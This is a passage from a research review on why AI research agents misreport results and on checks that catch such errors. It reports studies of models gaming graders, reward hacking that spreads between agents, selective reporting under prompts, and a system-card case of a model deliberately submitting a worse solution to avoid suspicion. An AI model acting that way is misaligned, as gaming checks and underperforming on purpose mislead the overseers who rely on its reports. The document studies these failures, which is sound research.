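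These are rough figures from older replication studies. The drug discovery estimate relies partly on a 2012 attempt to reproduce 53 landmark cancer studies, so two of the three fields overlap, yet their gaps differ by 25 points. None of the estimates covers machine learning, where most research agents work. The closest evidence is a review, cited by Lee, of 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. In 93% of them, the researchers claimed to beat traditional methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. A model trained on such papers might learn that weak baselines are normal.

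Chauhan also argues that AI research systems make the distortion worse at each stage. He estimates that searching, writing and automated review multiply it by 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a total of about 2.18. But these multipliers are cautious guesses based on related research, and Chauhan did not measure them in a working system. He also defines them as at least 1, so the calculation could never show a system reducing the distortion.

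Publication bias could make agents miss prior work too. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs out with use. Many older studies supported it, but a large replication in 2016 found little evidence for it. An agent asked for ways to improve self-control could find the older studies, miss the replication, and present a discredited idea as promising.

Lee treats the idea that models inherit the literature's optimism as an untested hypothesis. To test it, Lee proposes giving models the plans of several hundred completed clinical trials and checking whether the models overrate the failed trials' chances of success.

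The indirect evidence is mixed. *OptimismBench* (2026) asked 16 models for probabilities in 60 pairs of opposite scenarios, and 14 of them leaned towards good outcomes. Only Anthropic's leading models leaned towards bad ones. Yet Claude Opus 4.8 had the second-highest rate of overclaiming in the August audit by Fei and colleagues, so a model that forecasts pessimistically may still overstate its own results. Alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave well, reduced optimism in all five pairs of Qwen models and increased it in all four pairs of Llama models, so a model's optimism depends on more than the text it first learned from.

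In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose 288 changes to existing programs, half meant to raise the score and half meant to lower it. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, then predicted each new score. Their predictions showed no general bias towards improvement. When a change made no difference, they predicted close to no difference on average.

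Bansal and colleagues also report that all five models underestimated large changes. When a score rose by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted a rise of about 1.2. Any imperfect forecaster will show this pattern, because large changes are partly due to things it can't foresee, so the pattern isn't evidence of caution. Regressing actual changes on predicted changes gives a slope of 0.49/0.61 ≈ 0.80, which is the share of variance explained divided by the slope of predicted on actual changes. For each extra unit of change that Opus 5.5 predicted, the actual change grew by only about 0.8, so its forecasts of both rises and falls were, if anything, slightly too large.

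This evidence doesn't rule out inherited optimism, since forecasting an experiment's results is different from reporting them. Bansal and colleagues also cite a study in which models overestimated effects in social science, so the optimism may vary by field.

Training text can cause coding errors more directly. In the four projects that Trehan and Chopra ran, Claude Code repeatedly used outdated commands and abandoned software packages, presumably learned from old code, although it had instructions to use modern ones. When these caused errors, it often went back to the old versions. But such mistakes usually just cause a crash.

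### Scores that reward guessing

A language model "hallucinates" when it confidently states a plausible falsehood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, mostly OpenAI researchers, argue that the usual way of scoring models encourages this.

Suppose a test asks for somebody's birthday. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model that is 30% sure of a date can expect 0.3 points from guessing and nothing from admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from guessing is:

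p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score for thresholds of 0%, 50% and 75%, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1 and 3 points. (The paper prints the last penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

| Model's confidence | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
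| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

"I don't know" always earns 0, so guessing is never worse when wrong answers carry no penalty. With a penalty of 3, the model should guess only in the last row.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which scores a program by whether it passes a set of tests. Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises its expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

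The argument is mathematical, and the survey of benchmarks shows that the incentive exists. Neither shows how much the incentive changes a model's behaviour. Measuring that would require an experiment that trained the same model under both scoring rules.

The same incentive to guess exists in research. A missing result in a table is like "I don't know", and a reviewer who has only the paper will mark it down, while an invented number may get through, as Jr. AI Scientist's made-up ablation studies did. But this incentive explains invented numbers much better than misattributed ones. An agent gains nothing by guessing a number that is already in its files, so when it reports the wrong entry, there is probably another cause.

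### Training to please raters and graders

Developers also have people rate answers against each other, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) says that Sharma and colleagues found that models trained this way shift their answers towards a user's beliefs, partly because the ratings rewarded agreement over correctness. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

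Trehan and Chopra believe that this training explains why their agents kept announcing success. One agent took an error of exactly zero as confirmation of its hypothesis, when it was a strong sign that something had broken. Trehan and Chopra inferred this explanation from what they saw and didn't test it. It is also incomplete, because the person who sets a research agent to work often hasn't expressed any opinion for it to agree with, so the agent would have to be pleasing a reader it had imagined.

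*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides better evidence that training can produce something like this. It studies reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a grader, usually a program, scores the attempts. The model should learn to do the task well, but it could also learn to do whatever gets a high score. The two look identical as long as good work gets the highest scores.

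To tell them apart, the researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from one training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies on opposite sets of made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

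| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. In a broader set of coding tests, the grader's influence also tended to grow during training. The effect changed relatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, so the model was probably not just becoming more responsive to documents in general.

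This experiment tests the cause, but not on research tasks. If research agents have learned the same habit, a grader that sees only the paper would give them a reason to make the paper look complete and the finding look important. These versions of o3 also had not gone through the safety training that finished products receive, and o3 is now an old model.

Højmark and colleagues also quote Anthropic's safety reports, called system cards, for two of its models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated during training about what a grader would probably check, then tailored their output to it. The report on Claude Mythos describes a model that got unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is a very clear case of a model misrepresenting its own work, but a single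 episode can't show how often it happens.

### Instructions that ask for a particular result

Prompts are much easier to change than training, so the evidence on their effects is more direct. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with instructions to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

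Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs with the neutral prompt and in 18 with the second prompt. Its estimates barely changed, though. The share that were statistically significant in the hypothesised direction rose from 19% to 26%, which could be chance. Codex, running GPT-5.5, changed little, reaching that conclusion in 3 runs with the neutral prompt and 5 with the second.

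Claude Code changed its conclusions mostly by dropping the rule for reaching them. With the neutral prompt, it often set a standard in advance, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Ten of its 20 conclusions with that prompt quoted such a rule, compared with only two with the second prompt. It rarely loosened a rule openly. A program that traces numbers to their sources would miss this, because only the conclusion changed.

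However, the prompt openly asked for selective reporting, so Claude Code was doing roughly what it was told. A milder prompt, which only told the agent that it believed in the hypothesis, raised the number of supportive verdicts from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. Both increases were small enough to be due to chance. In a separate reproduction benchmark, Alizadeh found that giving agents the original paper biased them on tasks where nobody could have reproduced the result, so knowing the expected answer may sometimes be enough to bias an agent.

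Balani and Panda tested pressure in both directions. They gave a model summaries of four invented studies with one of four instructions, and collected 30 reports for each combination of study and instruction. An AI judge, given the correct interpretation, then checked the reports' conclusions. The table shows how often a report reached the wrong conclusion.

| What the data showed | Neutral request | Request for honesty | Told to look for significance | Told to be brutally critical |
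|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect with another cause | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, in a large study | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No clear effect, in a study too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The 100% figure is misleading because, when the model looked for significance in the small study, it mostly did not claim an effect but stated too confidently that there was none. The judge found that only five of the 480 reports made results look better than they were.

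In the neutral column, the model got 119 of 120 conclusions right, which is evidence against any theory that models are inevitably optimistic about data. A research agent's task is different because it has to interpret messy results that it produced itself. The request for honesty didn't help, which fits what Peters and Chin-Yee found when they asked models for accurate summaries.

Balani and Panda also describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents analysed four published data sets that showed little or no effect. When asked outright for significant results, the agents refused and called the request misconduct. When the same search was presented as a way of reporting uncertainty, they tried one analysis after another and produced inflated estimates. The agents seem to have responded more to the wording of the request than to its consequences.

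The agents in the shadow evaluations had to produce a finished paper. That demand is an obvious possible cause of reporting errors, but none of these experiments varied it, so its effect is still conjecture.

### Details that get lost in long runs

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long run the harness has to shorten or drop earlier material. Trehan and Chopra's agents lost track of previous decisions and ran baselines with settings that differed from the plan. One agent wrote the paper without opening the early files, and its draft listed experiments without explaining why they had been run.

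These agents also judged their results from reports they had written during the experiments, not from the raw logs. If they wrongly reported a success, the error carried over into the paper. Caveats can also disappear as agents rewrite their reports. If a caveat has a 90% chance of surviving each rewrite, it has a 59% chance of surviving five (0.9⁵).

Lost details would explain many paper-code mismatches and misattributed numbers. They explain overclaiming less well, because an agent that forgot things at random should understate its results about as often as it overstates them. Forgetting would lead to more overstatement than understatement only if summaries left out limitations more often than findings. Peters and Chin-Yee's results suggest that they do, at least when models summarise other people's papers.

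The evidence consists of observations from a few projects. Trehan and Chopra had their agents log each session as a memory aid, but did not measure whether the logs helped. Length alone is probably not a major cause, since *Into the Unknown* found that it did not explain the failures after accounting for which agent had written each paper.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Research agents increasingly work in teams and build on one another's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether agents also pick up cheating from one another. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

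Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests required a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail that test. The agent was instructed not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't finish. It could cheat by, for example, writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Stating in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted raised the rate to 44% (30 of 68 cases). Agents in teams that had not yet shared any work, and whose instructions lacked that sentence, cheated in 6% of cases (4 of 68).

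Seeing a successful cheat had an even larger effect. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the team's record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat partly as permission and partly as a demonstration of how to cheat. The demonstration would explain why agents also copied rejected cheats.

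The effect of a warning depended on when it came. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already accepted it.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% for those that had not). The difference almost vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%). The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

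In research, the closest equivalent to the faulty test is a target score that no method can reach without cheating. An agent given such a target might copy a trick from a colleague's accepted submission instead of reporting the problem. But all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with no honest way to pass, so these percentages are weak evidence about ordinary research. Agents can also correct one another, as those in Ahmad and Schmidgall's community did. And many of the audited systems that overclaimed had no other team's work to copy.

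### Which causes fit which failures

The causes differ both in how well researchers have tested them and in how much they could explain.

| Possible cause | Best evidence that it affects models | Failures it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Positive bias in published papers | Correlational and mixed | Overclaiming, weak findings treated as important, missed null results |
| Scoring that rewards guessing | Mathematical argument | Fabricated results and references |
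| Raters who prefer agreement or confidence | Analysis of ratings; conjecture for research | Overclaiming |
| Training to satisfy a grader | Experiment on an older model | All four |
| Prompts that ask for a result | Experiments on data analysis | Overclaiming, weak findings treated as important |
| Details lost in long runs | Observation of a few projects | Paper-code mismatches, misattributed numbers |
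| Copying other agents | Experiments on programming | Code written to pass a test |

Training to satisfy a grader is the only cause here that could plausibly produce all four failures. A grader that reads only the finished paper can't tell that the agent spent just ten minutes searching for prior work or that the training loop never called the new method. It may also score a bold claim higher than a modest one. Training against many such graders would give an agent little reward for careful work that nobody checks.

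Even if one cause could explain all of these errors, it may not be the main cause of any particular one. Agents miss most of the relevant papers even on literature-search benchmarks, which award points only for finding them. This suggests that they lack the ability to find prior work, so a grader that rewarded honest reporting would probably not fix the problem.

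## Do human researchers make the same errors?

Human researchers also publish wrong numbers, unsupported claims and code that doesn't match the paper, and they did so long before AI agents wrote papers. Nobody knows whether people make these errors more or less often than AI systems do. The people who audited AI agents in 2026 read the agents' code and logs but did not check comparable human work in the same way.

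### Errors in papers written by people

Papers written before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 provide the cleanest baseline for human error, because almost no researcher could have used a capable chatbot before then.

Psychology papers usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that depends on the sample size) and a p-value, the chance of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. The first two numbers determine the third, so a program can recompute the p-value and check it for errors. For example, if a paper reports t = 2.00 with 28 degrees of freedom and "p < 0.05", the correct p-value is about 0.055, which just misses the usual threshold.

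In a 2016 paper, Nuijten and colleagues used a program called statcheck to check roughly 250,000 p-values. They found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues recount. About one paper in eight had an error that might have changed its conclusion. These serious errors were more common among results reported as significant, so human mistakes may also favour positive findings.

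Human researchers have long made data leakage errors too. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's 2023 survey, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also re-examined studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars. Complex models had seemed to beat an older statistical method, but most of the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors. Other researchers had already caught the leakage in the 294 papers, so the count doesn't show what share of all papers has it.

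*To Err Is Human* (2025) covers more recent machine-learning papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR. GPT-5 searched each paper for objective mistakes, such as faulty equations, contradictions and miscalculations, then checked each suspected mistake again to remove false alarms. It flagged an average of 4.7 errors per paper and at least one error in 99.2% of papers, as 程 reported in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

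The checker's precision was 83.2%, so about one flagged error in six was a false alarm. It also missed about 40% of the real errors. A rough estimate of the true number multiplies the count by the precision and divides it by the share of real errors found:

4.7 × 0.832 / 0.6 ≈ 6.5 errors per paper

This assumes that both rates hold for the whole collection. Mathematics and formulas accounted for 54% of the errors. Most of the errors are probably minor, but about 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 24% of the ICLR papers had at least one that could affect how a reader interprets the results.

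The average number of flagged errors per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The 2021 figure is the better human baseline because those papers predate ChatGPT. The rise could come from careless use of AI, but longer papers or more mathematics would also produce it.

These figures have no close equivalent in the audits of AI agents, which mostly compared papers with their files. The GPT-5 checker looked for mistakes visible in the paper, so a paper could pass it and still describe an experiment that the code never ran.

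### Human papers and their code

Iversen, Nasri and colleagues provide the closest human counterpart to the audits' mismatch counts in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. They had an AI agent compare claims with code in a random sample of 100 experimental papers from NeurIPS 2025, then used a second pass to try to refute the agent's findings.

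The agent could retrieve code for 87 of the papers. It reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. Most were missing code or mismatches between the paper's description and the code, though the agent also reported bugs and serious flaws in method.

Eleven machine-learning researchers checked 120 of these findings, from 30 papers, and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. Their check shows that the agent raised few false alarms, but not how many discrepancies it missed.

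The agent could find the code behind every result it tried to trace for only 8% of papers. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 16% of AI-written papers that passed every integrity check in *Into the Unknown*. A paper fails Iversen and colleagues' test if a researcher ran the experiment properly but left one script out of the public release, even though every number in the paper may be right. An AI agent in a benchmark hands over its whole working folder, so it rarely has this problem.

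### The ICML 2026 reproductions

Rerunning the experiments is a more direct test. In July 2026, SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, tried to do this for all 168 oral papers at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. Oral papers are those selected for talks, in this case about 0.7% of 23,918 submissions. SAI's agents read each paper, downloaded its code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with the paper's claims.

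They reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80% in only eight. News accounts agree on these counts but not on the total number of papers. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心 (Synced), gives 105 completed reproductions, so the shares are 32% and 8%. 程 gives 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, which raises the shares to 37% and 9%.

If the 92 papers are among the 105, both accounts can be right only if none of the other 13 papers passed 40%. That is unlikely, because the median score hardly changed when SAI included papers with fewer claims. One account probably gives the counts for the wrong group of papers, which would be an example of human misattribution. Using 92 or 105 as the total makes little difference to the result.

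SAI's agents reproduced 28% to 30% of the claims in the median paper, depending on the minimum number of checkable claims a paper needed for inclusion. When SAI excluded experiments the agents had skipped, stopped early or could not fit on their hardware, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. A good part of the shortfall therefore came from experiments the agents never finished.

Other attempts failed because of missing files, broken software packages or results that differed from the paper's. Four papers depended on models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly.

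Two of SAI's examples closely resemble the errors of AI agents. One is a paper-code mismatch, in which the paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%, about eight times as many. The other paper had a table of reliability scores from an AI judge, but its code contained neither the judge nor any script that could produce the table. The table could be invented or the release could just be incomplete, and the public files aren't enough to tell which.

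程 opens the article by saying that 58 of the 92 papers can no longer be reproduced. But 58 is the number that did not pass the 40% mark, and SAI's agents may have reproduced several claims in many of those papers. 程 does add that failing to reproduce a paper is very different from showing fraud.

Another reason for caution is that the agents can fail on claims that would hold up in a perfect attempt. If a share s of the claims would hold up, and the agents succeed on a share a of those, the expected score is s × a. For example, if the agents succeed on 70% of those claims, a score of 42% implies that 60% of all the claims would hold up. The 70% is only an illustration, but agents do fail often, as Salunkhe and colleagues' tests showed.

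Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a much larger and looser effort from about the same time, a 19-day challenge in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test 2,226 accepted papers. An automated judge graded their reports.

| Result | Papers | Share of 2,226 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | About 1,135 | 51% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | About 512 | 23% |
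| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 | 11% |

A paper can appear in more than one row. The last row shows that the outcome depends partly on who tries to reproduce the paper. The 11% figure underestimates this effect, because conflicting outcomes were possible only for papers that several teams attempted.

Many of the attempts were also small. The organisers offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 people who joined and requested it, according to ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026). SAI estimated that fully rerunning an oral paper would cost a median of about $8,900, with 17 papers above $100,000 and one close to $2.2 million. One entry in the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* used a stand-in for the paper's own method, giving a language model ten problems and checking whether extra attempts helped. This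 provides almost no evidence about whether the paper is right, and the entry labelled its two results "toy-scale" and listed none as verified.

### Invented references under human names

In December 2025, GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, found more than 50 hallucinated items in papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that several human reviewers had missed them. Voss calls the items claims, while the AI company K-Dense describes them as citations. Dividing the number of items by the 19,619 submissions ICLR received that year would give a misleading rate, because it would count only the cases GPTZero caught and assume that GPTZero had checked every submission.

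These papers listed human authors, but a language model may have invented the references. Someone may have asked a model to write the section on earlier work and never checked it, or a model may have written the whole paper. It's also possible that a person garbled a real reference while copying it from another paper, as people did long before language models existed.

The type of error is only a weak clue to whether a person or a language model made it. A convincing reference to a paper that never existed probably came from a language model. A reference to a real paper with the wrong year or a missing author could have come from either, since Romanov and colleagues found many such references in the output of AI agents. The people who sign a paper are responsible for its errors in either case.

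Rules against using AI don't remove the uncertainty, because some people break them. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 506 reviewers linked to them had broken its rules on language models. These reviewers had to review other people's papers as a condition of submitting their own. The violations concerned their reviews, not the rejected papers.

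The reproduction figures have the same problem. Many of the NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026 papers probably involved AI help with the code or text, so the figures reflect people working with AI, and AI's share of the work is unknown.

### What the human figures leave out

Researchers rarely publish their logs, failed runs and intermediate files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that in conventional publishing, outsiders can't check whether a number came from the run that supposedly produced it. If a person copies the baseline's score into the row for the new method, statcheck and similar programs will detect the error only if the number contradicts something else in the paper. The rate of misattributed numbers in human papers is therefore unknown. Ding and colleagues found that AI developers are often no more open, but the auditors avoided this problem by running the agents themselves.

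Published papers have also passed selection. The audits counted everything an agent produced, including work a person would have abandoned, whereas the ICML orals had been chosen over more than 99% of submissions. Selection should remove some bad papers, so unselected human drafts may contain more errors than published papers do. But reviewers may also favour striking claims and ambitious experiments, which are harder to reproduce, so selection could raise or lower the error rate overall.

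There is hardly any human baseline for missed prior work, since Gupta and Pruthi looked for copied ideas only in AI-written documents. The closest baseline for overclaiming comes from Peters and Chin-Yee, who compared AI summaries with those of medical experts. But the experts were summarising other people's articles, so they had less reason to exaggerate than researchers describing their own results.

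### A fair comparison

A fair test would give people and AI agents the same research questions, computing budget and reporting rules. Both groups would have to save every run, and the evaluators would count every paper, including those nobody would have submitted. The human group would either work without AI or log each use of it. Kirgis and colleagues came close to this with their shadow evaluations, but they did not audit the human papers' run records for errors.

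The two sets of papers would also need a common definition of an error. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) makes a start on this for studies of public policy, with a shared list of error types and a test of how many errors an AI checker detects. On the test with single errors, detection rose from around 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% with the best model of July 2026. An error count made with last year's checker therefore can't be compared with one made with this year's.

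Using the same checker for human and AI papers can still be unfair if one group comes with more evidence. Suppose that every paper contains four errors, and that the checker finds 90% of them in AI papers, which come with complete logs, but 50% in human papers, for which it has only the paper and some code. It will report an average of 3.6 errors per AI paper and two per human paper, making the AI papers look nearly twice as bad. People would also need to check a sample of papers from both groups without knowing who wrote them.

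Such a study would need about 130 papers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, if 50% of human papers had paper-code mismatches, against the 67% in *Into the Unknown*. At about 100 hours per project, as in Si and colleagues' study, the human papers alone would take roughly 13,000 hours. Asking laboratories for the complete files of papers they have already finished would take much less work, but the laboratories that agreed would probably be the ones with the tidiest records.

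## Which checks catch these errors?

Checks that use an agent's code, logs and result files catch many more of these errors than checks of the paper alone. Missed prior work and unimportant findings are harder to catch, because the evidence for them is mostly outside the agent's files.

### Reading only the paper

Zhang and colleagues tested how far they could trust manuscript-only review. They gave 200 human-written papers submitted to the ICLR 2025 conference, half of them accepted, to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that scores papers from 0 to 10.

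| Reviewer | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 6.54 | 5.02 | 1.52 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 5.59 | 5.34 | 0.25 |

The AI reviewer's scores also had standard deviations of 0.59 and 0.75 within the two groups, so their scores overlap heavily. If the scores follow bell curves, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time.

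The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI reviewer, because ICLR used the human scores to help decide which papers to accept. Those scores would separate accepted papers from rejected ones even if the reviewers had little insight. A fairer test would compare the AI with a second human panel that had no part in the decisions.

Measuring how many known errors a model finds is a more direct test. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported were among the 91, though more of its reports could be correct, since the papers may contain errors that nobody has recorded.

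Newer systems do much better, at least on mathematics. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) ran tests on 29 errors from SPOT, all in equations or proofs. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%). Google's tool, running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). It divides a paper into parts, uses more computing on the difficult ones, and merges the reports from each part.

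These results aren't comparable with the 21.1%, which covered every kind of error in SPOT and came from a stricter grader. The newer model's training data may also have included descriptions of some of the errors, because corrections and retractions are public.

Jayaram and colleagues don't say how many false alarms the tool raised on these papers. Researchers also tried it on their own papers before submitting them to two computer science conferences. Among those who answered a survey, 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Running a model repeatedly would find more errors but produce more false alarms. If each run reports ten problems and has a 10% chance of finding the critical one, ten runs produce about 100 reports to check and still have a 35% chance of missing it.

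In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers and had 12 AI systems review the copies. The errors ranged from a slightly wrong decimal to percentages that added up to more than 100. The table shows the share of the errors that some of the systems found.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics papers | Machine-learning papers |
|---|---|---|
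| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Skepthical, the researchers' own system | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7% | Not tested |

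The instructions mattered about as much as the model. Claude Code found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors when the prompt only asked for a referee report, and 61.0% when the prompt gave detailed instructions. With the short prompt, it wrote no code to check the numbers, although it could have. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) similarly reports that asking two open-weight models to verify the paper under review raised their detection of 145 known errors from 12.1% to 22.2%.

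Even detailed instructions don't guarantee that an agent will do a check. Claude Code could have downloaded the papers cited in the astrophysics manuscripts but never did, and it found 26.7% of the planted citation errors. Skepthical, which has to retrieve cited papers, found 46.7%. Retrieval gave Skepthical no advantage in machine learning, probably because the models had already been trained on much of that literature.

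False alarms made up less than 10% of most systems' reports. But 67% of the mathematical errors that the systems reported in the machine-learning papers were false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which of these reports were false, so the comparison may favour their system.

All of these planted errors were visible in the text or in a cited source, whereas a paper-code mismatch often isn't.

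### Checking the plan before the experiment runs

Catching a bad experiment early avoids a wasted run. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this in *Tampered ML*. They took experiment plans from papers at leading machine-learning conferences and made a copy of each with one flaw added, such as changing a second factor along with the one under test. The two plans in each of the 1,858 pairs typically differed in about 2% of their text.

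Claude Opus 5 chose the sounder plan in 77.9% of the pairs. It got credit for a pair only if it chose correctly with the plans shown in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. In practice, a reviewer usually sees only one plan. When Opus 5 scored each plan separately on a sample of 1,000 pairs, its accuracy fell to 68.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Its accuracy on ordinary flaws is probably higher, because the benchmark leaves out pairs that were easy for several models. Human checks also suggest that about 14% of the pairs don't have a clear flaw, and no reviewer could reliably get those right.

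Models often noticed a flaw and then excused it. One preferred a plan that leaked information, reasoning that disclosing the leak was better than leaving the procedure unspecified. Two models did better when the prompt said that one plan was flawed, and better still when it named the type of flaw. A reviewer that looks for specific problems, such as leakage or an unfair baseline, may therefore catch more errors than a reviewer that gives a general opinion.

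### Adding the code and logs

In artifact-aware review, reviewers judge a paper together with its code, logs and result files. In ResearchArena, the three agents that wrote the papers also reviewed all 117 of them this way. They could read each other's files but not change them. They gave lower scores than the Stanford reviewer, which saw only the text.

| Agent that wrote the papers | Score from the text alone | Score with code and logs | Change |
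|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | −0.85 |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | −0.42 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | −0.86 |

Claude Code's lead over Codex almost disappeared when the three agents scored the papers with the files. This makes sense because Codex's papers had far fewer mismatches with their files. But the two sets of scores came from different reviewers with different instructions, so some of the drop may only mean that one set was stricter. Zhang and colleagues could have settled this by having the three agents also score the papers without the files, but they didn't.

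A comparison within each set of scores is more convincing. Codex's papers on subjects that need graphics processors scored 0.61 points higher than its other papers when judged from the text alone, but 0.03 points lower when judged with the files. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write polished papers in these popular fields but have more trouble running the experiments.

Luo and colleagues ran a more controlled test by having Gemini 2.5 Flash audit the same projects with and without the files. For each of four flaws, they assembled 200 projects by AI research systems, 100 with the flaw and 100 without. The model had to classify each project as having the flaw or not, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

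| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of test data sets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did hardly better than chance when it had only the paper. Some of the improvement on leakage may be due to how the researchers made the examples. The systems rarely or never leaked data by themselves, so the researchers changed the code to train on the test set and edited the logs to match. Training on the test set is easier to spot than a subtle leak such as normalising the data too early.

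The auditor also raised too many false alarms to work unsupervised. With the files, it caught 78% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If ten in every 100 projects had a particular flaw, it would flag about eight of them and wrongly flag 27 others, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a 2025 model, and newer models may do better.

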